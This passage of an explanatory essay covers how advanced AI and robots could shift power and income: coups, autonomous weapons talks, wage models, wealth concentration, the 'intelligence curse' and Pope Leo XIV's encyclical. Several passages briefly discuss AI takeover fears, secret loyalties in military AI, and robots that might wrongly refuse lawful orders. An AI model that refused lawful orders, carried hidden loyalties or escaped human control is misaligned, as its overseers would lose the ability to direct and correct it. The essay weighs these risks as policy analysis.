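Much of their argument concerns mental work, and AI that could do only that would leave people with a good deal of leverage. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters had won limits on AI the year before, after a strike of nearly five months. The dockworkers had leverage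 because the ports couldn't unload ships without them, and they would lose it if robots could do the unloading. Since manual work is proving harder to automate than office work, a government may still need its mechanics and dockers long after it has stopped needing most of its civil servants.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is questionable, because in the early stages people can still vote and strike, and they could use both to delay the later stages. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make delay hard, because countries and companies that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. People would also have to notice their loss of influence in time, and a booming economy with falling crime would give them little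 cause for alarm.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares the process to what happened to the English aristocracy. He says in a podcast by Wilbin that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but industry created a huge new source of wealth in which they mostly had no share. Many aristocrats nevertheless kept their houses and a comfortable income, because the people who overtook them still respected property law. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that machines, or the states that run on them, would have the same reasons to respect it.

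### Would dictatorships grow faster?

Rivalry between countries could make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an industrial explosion might shift power away from democracies, because authoritarian governments can make people save more and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether such a government could still achieve industrial dominance after losing the race to AGI.

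Binder's doubling times give a rough idea of how much saving might matter. The economy doubles in a year if people consume nothing and in 20 months if they consume half the output. After five years, the first economy would be 32 times its original size and the second 8 times. A dictatorship that saved everything would therefore be four times as large as a democracy that started at the same size but consumed half its output.

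Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why twice a rival's output could be worth a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from the recent doubling time of national economies, about 30 years. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. For example, India's output is several times Switzerland's, but its technology is not decades ahead.

The advantage in saving is also uncertain. The Soviet Union invested a large share of its output for decades and still fell behind, because it invested badly. Democracies have made sacrifices when they were frightened enough. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted about two-fifths of its output to the war. In an industrial explosion, voters could keep half the output and still get rich very quickly.

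Politics might help dictators more than savings do. In *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, Hiebert expects public anxiety about robots to be hardest to manage in open societies, while authoritarian states focus on fitting new tools into their existing systems of control.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, examines whether a country could dominate the world through growth alone, without attacking anyone. A small group ruling such a country would have no foreign power to fear.

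Under ordinary growth this can't happen. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one always stays the same number of times bigger. But Davidson thinks growth would speed up as robots and AI added to the supply of labour, and he illustrates this with the formula

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

Here *Y₀* is an economy's starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets how fast output grows. Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and *k* is 0.1. After four years the first has reached 10 and the second 1.7. After 4.9 years they have reached 100 and 2. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at five years, so the formula must stop holding before then, but the gap is already very wide.

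Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest, and the United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might pass half alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share that starts at a quarter can't grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73 per cent, close to Davidson's figure of 70.

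No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson supposes that suddenly ending trade might cut output to a third of its previous level. That would be a disaster today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and a determined government might accept the loss.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore make money by, for example, telling workers in Germany how to build robots in German factories, and many of the first robots able to copy themselves would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of American companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that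 had staged a coup might block them, since obedient AI would give it far more control over the economy than an elected government has.

Potential partners might also worry about being left behind later. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and exclude the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, because its government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

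*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulates a race between two economies under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs the follower catches up, because technology spreads or the leader can't build fast enough. In others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without an intelligence explosion, for example if widespread use of AI produces data that improves it, or if the profits pay for more hardware. The follower has a much better chance of catching up if it acts while the gap is small. The simulations show that lasting dominance is possible, but they can't show how likely it is. They also assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control.

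### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Weapons that need no human approval for each strike already exist. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it, so that person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot chooses every target by remote control. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

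Firm evidence about the use of autonomous weapons is scarce. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a given attack. In the best-known case, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any drone had chosen a target and killed someone without human help.

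Armies have a good reason to want such weapons that has nothing to do with coups. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that needs no link can keep flying towards its target.

The ordinary laws of war apply to these weapons. Whoever uses them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons couldn't agree to negotiate a binding one when they met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The convention is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

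About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections forced delegates to cancel several formal meetings. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The delegates gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

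The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that it wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. It also noted that 163 states had backed a General Assembly call to negotiate an instrument the month before. The UN secretary-general and the Pope support binding rules too. Some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of the 1997 landmine ban treaty did this and got a strong text, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined.

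Even a strong protocol might do little to stop a coup. The convention covers armed conflict, but not riots or other internal disturbances. A president who sent police robots against demonstrators, as the tsar sent the Volynsky regiment, would answer mostly to the law of his own country, and he might control its courts by then.

### What could still stop a ruler with robots?

Robots need spare parts, power and repairs, so a ruler who dismissed his soldiers would still depend on mechanics. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether an automated economy would need thousands of workers or tens of millions, which affects how many people he would depend on. But mechanics can't stop a coup as quickly as soldiers, whose refusal has an immediate effect. A fully charged, recently serviced robot may run for days or weeks after the mechanics walk out, and by then the robots could have arrested the strike's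 leaders. The mechanics' best chance would come later, when worn parts and empty warehouses made it hard for the ruler to stay in power.

Soldiers may also lose their power to block a ruler well before mechanics do, because repairing an engine takes dexterous hands and firing a gun from a drone does not. For years, a ruler might be able to use machines to keep people off the streets but still need human workers to repair the machines. Those workers would have more bargaining power than anyone else in the country, at least until robots could do the repairs.

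Other countries' robots may deter a ruler from invading his neighbours, but foreign governments seldom go to war over a cancelled election, and they might even sell him the robots. A foreign supplier with access to the software could switch them off, so he would depend on that supplier instead of on his own people. This foreign check matters less the more of the supply chain a country owns, and it would disappear if one country outgrew the rest. The ruler would also have to guard the access codes, because anyone who stole them could replace him with just as little help.

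The law could require military robots to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must when an order is plainly criminal. Davidson and his co-authors want governments and AI developers to adopt such rules, examine systems for secret loyalties and prevent any one person from controlling military AI. A robot might easily recognise that it shouldn't fire on a peaceful crowd. But executive coups often look legal while they are happening, and it would have more trouble judging orders from a president who declares an emergency, cites an article of the constitution and produces a judge who agrees with him.

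Giving robots the power to refuse orders also carries risks. A robot army built to refuse illegal orders might refuse legal ones by mistake, and people who fear an AI takeover don't want machines to overrule humans. Designers could reduce this danger by making a robot that refuses an order stop and do nothing. Several independent institutions would also have to approve any change to the software, because a ruler who could retrain the robots could remove their ability to refuse.

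Automation directly weakens strikes and mutinies, but not a rule like this. Even so, a legislature has to get the rule built into the machines while human soldiers and workers can still make a government obey the law. If it waits until the president alone controls the robots, he can ignore the legislature.

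## What happens to wages and ownership if machines can do all work?

If machines could do every job as well as people, wages could not stay for long above the cost of having a machine do the same work. Workers might still earn more than they do today, or they might be unable to buy food. Either way, most income would go to the machines' owners. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall, how concentrated ownership would become, and what governments, even those that still answered to voters, could do about it.

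### Why workers would have nowhere to go

In 1900 about four in ten American workers were on farms, and today fewer than two in a hundred are. Tractors and harvesters took over the work, and the farmers' children went to factories and later to offices. Economists usually cite this history when someone predicts that machines will ruin workers. But David Ricardo, one of the greatest economists, came to have doubts. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers, yet by 1821 his views had undergone "a considerable change", as Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills*.

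Earlier machines always left a large class of work they could not do, and AI without robots would still leave manual work. If software can diagnose a burst pipe in seconds, a plumber can fix more pipes in a day, and her manual work becomes more valuable. But if robots can also do the repair, she has to compete with them, and so does everyone in the trades she might move into.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $5,000 a year for power and repairs. Leaving out interest, it costs $15,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours as a person, one person's work costs $5,000 a year, and no firm will keep paying a person much more than that for the same work.

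The limit would not apply immediately. While robots were scarce, firms would bid up robot rents to about the cost of a worker. Wages would fall only as factories made enough robots to bring rents down, which could take years. The eventual wage might be too low to live on.

### A small economy with robots

A simple model shows what happens to everybody's income. An economy has *L* workers, *R* robots that can each do exactly what a worker does, and *K* units of other capital, such as buildings and tools. Its output is

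*Y = K^(1/3) (L + R)^(2/3)*

Doubling everything doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is

*w = (2/3) (K / (L + R))^(1/3)*

The table starts with 100 workers and 100 units of capital, then adds 300 robots.

| | No robots | 300 robots, capital still 100 | 300 robots, capital 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 252 | 400 |
| Wage per worker | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
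| Total wages | 67 | 42 | 67 |
| Owners' income | 33 | 210 | 333 |
| Workers' share of output | two-thirds | one-sixth | one-sixth |

In the middle column, four times as many hands share the same tools, so each adds less and the wage falls by more than a third. In the last column, the tools have also increased fourfold, and the wage returns to its original level. In both cases the labour share, the part of income paid to human workers, falls to one-sixth, because only a quarter of the hands are human. The labour share can therefore fall even when wages don't. A worker in the last column can buy as much as before, although the economy is four times as large.

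In the middle column, taking 12 per cent of the owners' income would fully replace the lost wages. Restoring the workers' share to two-thirds of output would require 60 per cent of the owners' income in either case with robots. The model leaves out land, inventions and the cost of building the robots, and economists who study the question mostly differ about which of these to include.

### A race between automation and investment

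Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how automation spreads over time. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a rising threshold, and the tasks above it still need people. They define AGI as AI that can do every task a person can, a stricter definition than one covering only most cognitive work.

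The tasks in an economy complement one another, as a house needs both a roof and walls. Each advance in automation therefore makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks left to people, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers because more output from the automated tasks makes the human ones scarcer by comparison.

Workers remain scarce only while there is enough capital to do all the tasks that machines can do. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, this requires more than nine times as much capital as labour, in the model's units. At 99 per cent, it requires more than 99 times as much. If automation advances faster than investment, people end up doing tasks that machines could do, and their wage falls to what a machine earns.

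In one of the four futures that Korinek and Suh simulate, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year, much as they have in rich countries. In another, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In a third, this takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. The economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, but with the numbers in the simulation, wages fall by nearly two-thirds.

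In the fourth future, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but many hard tasks remain. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Somebody who was 55 when the collapse began might retire before wages recovered.

Automation can also be too slow for workers. If some tasks always remain, the simulation's numbers imply these long-run results:

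| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Growth in wages each year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

The exact figures depend on generous assumptions about how productive machines are. The general pattern, in which faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them, is more believable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may decline if automation goes too fast, even if machines never become able to do all work.

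Scarce materials worsen the outlook for wages. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income, and rerun the slow scenario. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers have lost their scarcity value, even though some tasks still require people. This happens because limited minerals hold back investment, and automation eventually outpaces it. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the returns to all inputs, including labour.

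### Do wages fall or not?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, reaches a more cheerful conclusion about wages but an equally bleak one about labour's share of income. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that, with enough of it, AI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

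People who accept all this often reply with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage: even if machines are better at everything, they should specialise where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Restrepo explains why this fails for bottlenecks. Suppose machines grew all the food and people built all the houses. Food production would keep expanding with computing power but housebuilding would not, so it would soon pay to move some machines to the building sites. From then on, a builder would earn what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. That wage would stay above zero because the machine could be doing other work, but it wouldn't rise as the economy grew.

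If machines can do all work, labour's share of income dwindles to nothing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^15 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. By that measure, 8 billion people still have about 8,000 times the computing power of the machines. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make humanity's contribution negligible.

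Even so, he proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If some workers set up a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most value, so workers outside the zone must be earning at least as much.

This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's workers need only their own skills to recreate the past economy. In the small model above, they would also need tools, and they would compete with 300 robots for them. With capital fixed at 100, the rent on a unit of it rises from 0.33 to 0.84, so workers who rented their old tools back would keep less than before. Restrepo accepts that his proof breaks down when other resources are limited. He adds that the total income from wages and those resources would still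 rise, as it does in the small model, from 100 to 126. But that is reassuring only to people who own some of the resources. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", although many people own their labour but no land.

Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects a gradual transition in which total wages keep rising. If machines are plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, each breakthrough can suddenly wipe out the pay of one occupation, while workers whose tasks AI can't yet do temporarily earn much more. Office work seems closer to the second case because companies can copy new software at once, while manual work is probably closer to the first because somebody has to build the robots.

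### How parents could gain and their children lose

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models less capable machines, which replace unskilled workers but still need skilled ones. In the model, two generations are alive at a time. The young are unskilled and live on wages. They invest half their wages in training and machines, so when they are old they have skills and own the machines.

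Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53, while the old get a windfall, which they spend. The young save half of their smaller wage, so the next generation starts with fewer skills and machines. Total output ends up higher than before, but everyone born later is worse off over their lifetime, and only the generation that was old when productivity jumped gains.

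Sachs and Kotlikoff call their model highly stylised, and it leaves out important things such as inheritance and any improvement in machines after the first. Using a later version, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that a small improvement in robots can harm later generations, while a large one helps them. Harm is more likely when people save little. The mechanism requires only that machines lower the pay of people who have not yet had time to acquire assets, so it can operate without full automation.

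In both papers, governments can prevent the harm by transferring some of the windfall from the old to the young and their descendants. But Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues warn in *Robots Are Us* that blunt measures, such as forcing companies to make their technology open source, can make matters worse.

### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income came from machines, the distribution of wealth would matter much more than it does now. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a long argument about this with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. It returns to Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated hammers, hammers became less valuable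 and the workers needed to use them became more valuable, so wages rose. But they expect him to be right about the future, because robots would not need workers to operate them.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house in Kansas City will gain much from automation, because it plays no part in making robots. Shares should do better, but their ownership is more unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. For comparison, the highest national figure on record for income is 0.63,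 in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with the same fortune and earn 20 per cent a year, but one reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other reinvests half. After 50 years the first is about 33 times as rich as the second. The second family is not poor, since its fortune has grown more than a hundredfold. Whether the gap matters depends on what the first family can buy with its extra wealth, such as all the best land or control of a government. A family that started with nothing would still have nothing, because it would have no income to save.

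Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because imported machinery made their plentiful workers more productive. If machines don't need workers, a country with many workers and little capital no longer has an advantage that attracts investors.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because investors could quickly avoid a national one by investing elsewhere. If one of two countries raised its tax, investors could send all new investment to the other. That country would have twice as much capital in about a decade if capital earned 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year if it earned 100 per cent.

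Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they skip the most likely case, in which capital's share of income could rise from 40 per cent to 70 without ever reaching 100. He argues that it can reach 100 only if machines either replace people perfectly in every task or multiply forever, which happens only if one more machine is always worth building. Rapid progress makes that harder, because next year's robots make this year's obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist.

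Albrecht is right that a labour share of exactly zero is an extreme case, but a less extreme one would still change who holds the income. In the small model, 99 robots per worker would cut the labour share to two-thirds of 1 per cent, which for a family living on wages would be no better than zero. His strongest point is that investment might stop long before the share fell that far, if only for lack of land or energy.

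He also thinks workers would bear the burden of a capital tax. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax and the government takes half of their return, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 8 per cent. Fewer machines get built, so output and wages fall. International agreement wouldn't solve this, because savers anywhere can spend their money instead of investing it.

In the small model, workers could still end up better off. Suppose a 50 per cent tax on the owners' income, applied to the last column of the table, drives away half the robots and half the other capital. Total wages fall, as Albrecht predicts, from 67 to 62, but the tax raises 85. If the government gives that to the workers, they have 147. In a growing economy, the lost investment would compound, so a tax that looked generous at first might eventually leave everyone poorer than a lower one would. Albrecht's warning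 applies more strongly early in the transition, when wages still make up most of people's income.

Trammell and Patel have since added a note that in a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would keep people fed but wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating. They doubt that taxing land and minerals would raise enough, because income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of world income.

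The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates like this one rest on unstated assumptions. One is that property law will survive, so that the owners of robots can still collect the income. If AI takes over, or if one ruler commands all the machines, their shares may become worthless.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

A government that could tax machine owners might not want to share the money. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine name this problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries. Kulveit and colleagues give part of the explanation, which is that such governments depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government and every large company the same incentive.

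They say the common claim that people will always want human teachers misses the point, because even if parents want them, the state will no longer get a return on schools and jobless parents can't pay. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

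Drago and Laine's best evidence is a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once a ruler had AI surveillance and armed drones.

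Oman shows that a state can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need, even without democracy. But Oman has always needed soldiers, nurses and engineers, so its example doesn't show that the arrangement would survive if people lost every other kind of leverage too. Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions with helping it escape the resource curse. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much about institutions.

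AI also differs from oil because an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals with better or cheaper systems, while an oil field keeps its value whatever the neighbours do. Competition could shrink AI companies' profits and pass the gains to customers through lower prices, though the owners of land, power stations and robots might collect the money instead.

Companies need customers, but those customers don't have to be ordinary households. Drago and Laine describe an economy in which the owners of mines, data centres and robot factories sell to one another and build whatever they want, such as a colony on Mars. Rocket makers would stay busy in this economy even as supermarkets closed. Some people hope that the rich will have to keep everyone else from going broke in order to have customers, and Benzell and colleagues do find that machines can undermine their own customer base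 and shrink demand over time. But the rich could avoid that problem by selling to one another.

### What the hopeful outcomes need

Cheap goods are the simplest reason for hope. A household that earns $40,000 a year might spend $12,000 on rent and $28,000 on everything else. If its income fell by half but robots made everything except housing 90 per cent cheaper, it would need $14,800 to live as before and would have $20,000, so it would be better off. But if its rent also doubled to $24,000, it couldn't cover the rent. Cheap goods therefore help only if things that robots can't make more of, above all land and energy, stay affordable, and Moravec doubted that they would. Trammell and Patel don't expect a shortage of land soon. They note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which would help a household that can move there and has no job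 keeping it where it is.

People might also keep paying for work because a person does it. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks they will still prefer human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. This preference wouldn't have to be very strong to replace lost wages. If the owners in the last column of the table spent a fifth of their income on human services, they would pay out as much as all workers earned before the robots came. Korinek and Suh likewise find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing.

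Restrepo is less hopeful. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. They probably wouldn't, but medicine is a hard case for Thompson because patients mainly want to get well. Someone who goes to hear a friend sing, or to confess to a priest, wants that particular person, and a more powerful machine wouldn't be a substitute. Thompson's hope depends on how much of their income people will spend on things like that. It also depends on customers having money, and jobs serving a small class of owners might pay well without giving workers much independence.

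Tasks that only people can do would protect wages more securely, because that protection wouldn't depend on customers' preferences. Robots' hands are still poor, so such tasks could plausibly remain for some time. In Korinek and Suh's model, though, wages keep rising only if many such tasks remain as automation advances, investment keeps up with automation, and no scarce material becomes a bottleneck. Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

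Public ownership would give people an income whether or not they worked. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $300,000 per citizen, shows what this might look like. Spending 3 per cent of it a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. A country without such a fund would have to acquire shares in the machine companies through purchase or taxation, ideally before their value soared. It would then have to stop later governments from raiding the shares, and few countries with oil have managed to protect their oil wealth in this way.

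Elon Musk gives the most cheerful version. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that probably none of us would have a job and that there would be "universal high income" with no shortage of goods or services. There could be enough output for this. In the last column of the table, output per person is six times the old wage, so if workers split it equally with the same number of owners, each worker would get three times the old wage. But everyone would receive a high income only if a law entitled them to it and an owner paid. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Redistribution would also require voters who could still make the government act.

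### What employment figures show so far

Industrial robots have the longest record. In a study published in 2020, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets from 1990 to 2007, some with many jobs in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking, and others with few. To separate the effect of robots from other troubles in American industry, they used data on robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans in work by about 0.2 percentage points and average wages by about 0.42 per cent.

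Machines can therefore hurt workers even when other jobs exist, and for longer than the old story about farmers' children suggests. But the estimate shouldn't be extended in a straight line. At 300 robots per thousand workers, it would predict a fall of 60 percentage points in the employment rate, leaving hardly any Americans in work, and the small model has ten times as many robots as that. The robots in the study also did specific tasks, such as welding and lifting, so they couldn't replace a laid-off welder again in his next job.

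Studies of how recent AI affects employment disagree, partly because they measure different things. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records from millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This resembles the pattern Sachs and Kotlikoff described, in which the young lose first. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the fall, although the researchers compared workers within the same firms to limit the influence of such factors.

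Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Both findings could be true, because a company that stops hiring junior workers can harm the people it would have hired without changing the pay of its existing staff.

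Neither study covers robots, and humanoid robots are still too scarce to show up in national employment figures. Every economy studied so far still had plenty of work that machines couldn't do. Steady employment in such an economy is weak evidence against the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, because in two of their scenarios wages rise or hold up until shortly before they fall.

It would be more informative to follow the workers in one trade, such as warehouse packing, after machines had learned to do all of it. If they soon found other jobs at similar pay, the pattern of the past two centuries would still hold. It would be a bad sign if robots kept entering the workers' new trades before the workers had finished retraining.

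## What do churches and other religious authorities warn of?

Most of religious leaders' warnings about AI and robots concern exclusion, dehumanisation and the power of a few owners. They say much less about machines that escape human control. Many think a warehouse packer who lost her job to a robot would lose something important even if the government replaced her wages, because work also gives people a part in one another's lives.

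The most authoritative statement is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and it carries more authority than anything his officials publish. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and released it on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the factories and slums of industrial Europe. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also wrote that a few very rich men had laid on the working poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". Leo XIV warns of "new digital slaveries", according to Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026).

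In the 42,300-word encyclical, Leo never discusses superintelligence, AGI or machines that people can no longer control. He worries more about the powerful people who build and own the machines.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Pope Leo fears that the AI race could become a new Babel. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) describes the new Babel as a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. Leo contrasts it with the rebuilding of Jerusalem.

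The Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls are both ambitious construction projects, so Leo isn't objecting to ambition. They differ in who takes part and how the workers are valued. The Book of Nehemiah lists the people who repaired the walls, including goldsmiths, perfume makers and a local official with his daughters, and many of them worked on the stretch opposite their own house. An early medieval Jewish retelling of the Babel story says that nobody cared when a man fell from the tower, but the builders wept when a brick fell because it would take so long to bring up another.

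The comparison is less helpful for judging a real project. Jerusalem's walls were fortifications, and Nehemiah's builders kept their weapons beside them because hostile neighbours wanted to stop the work. An American official who wanted to build AI faster than China could easily claim to be rebuilding Jerusalem.

Pope Leo says technology isn't evil in itself, but he doesn't consider it neutral either. His point, as John Clark Levin summarises it in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, is that AI reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. For example, designers who give a police robot no way to refuse an order have made a political choice before anyone switches it on.

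### What efficiency leaves out

Much of the encyclical is about the "technocratic paradigm", a term Pope Francis used in *Laudato Si'* (2015) for letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions.

Suppose a nursing home buys robots that turn bedridden patients during the night. The patients get fewer bedsores, and the home needs half as many night staff. The manager has figures for both improvements but none for the conversations patients used to have with the person who turned them. If their families complain, she might start measuring loneliness and buy a robot that chats. Each purchase improves a measure of something worthwhile, but dying people end up spending their nights with machines without anyone having decided that they should.

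Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar drift in their work on gradual disempowerment, but they put more of the blame on competition. If a competing nursing home has cut its fees, even a manager who sees what her patients are losing may have to buy the robots. Francis and Leo also blame a way of thinking, which could lead a home with no competitors to make the same choice. A minimum staffing law for all nursing homes would help a great deal if competition is the main cause. It would help less if the popes are right, because managers would meet the requirement as cheaply as possible and still not ask what the staff were for.

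This criticism of efficiency is easy to take too far. A charity that compares how many lives it can save with vaccines or with hospital beds relies heavily on efficiency, and more children survive as a result. Francis objected to letting efficiency alone decide, so it would be fair to ask a manager whether she would ever accept a less efficient option, and why.

### Who chooses the machines' values?

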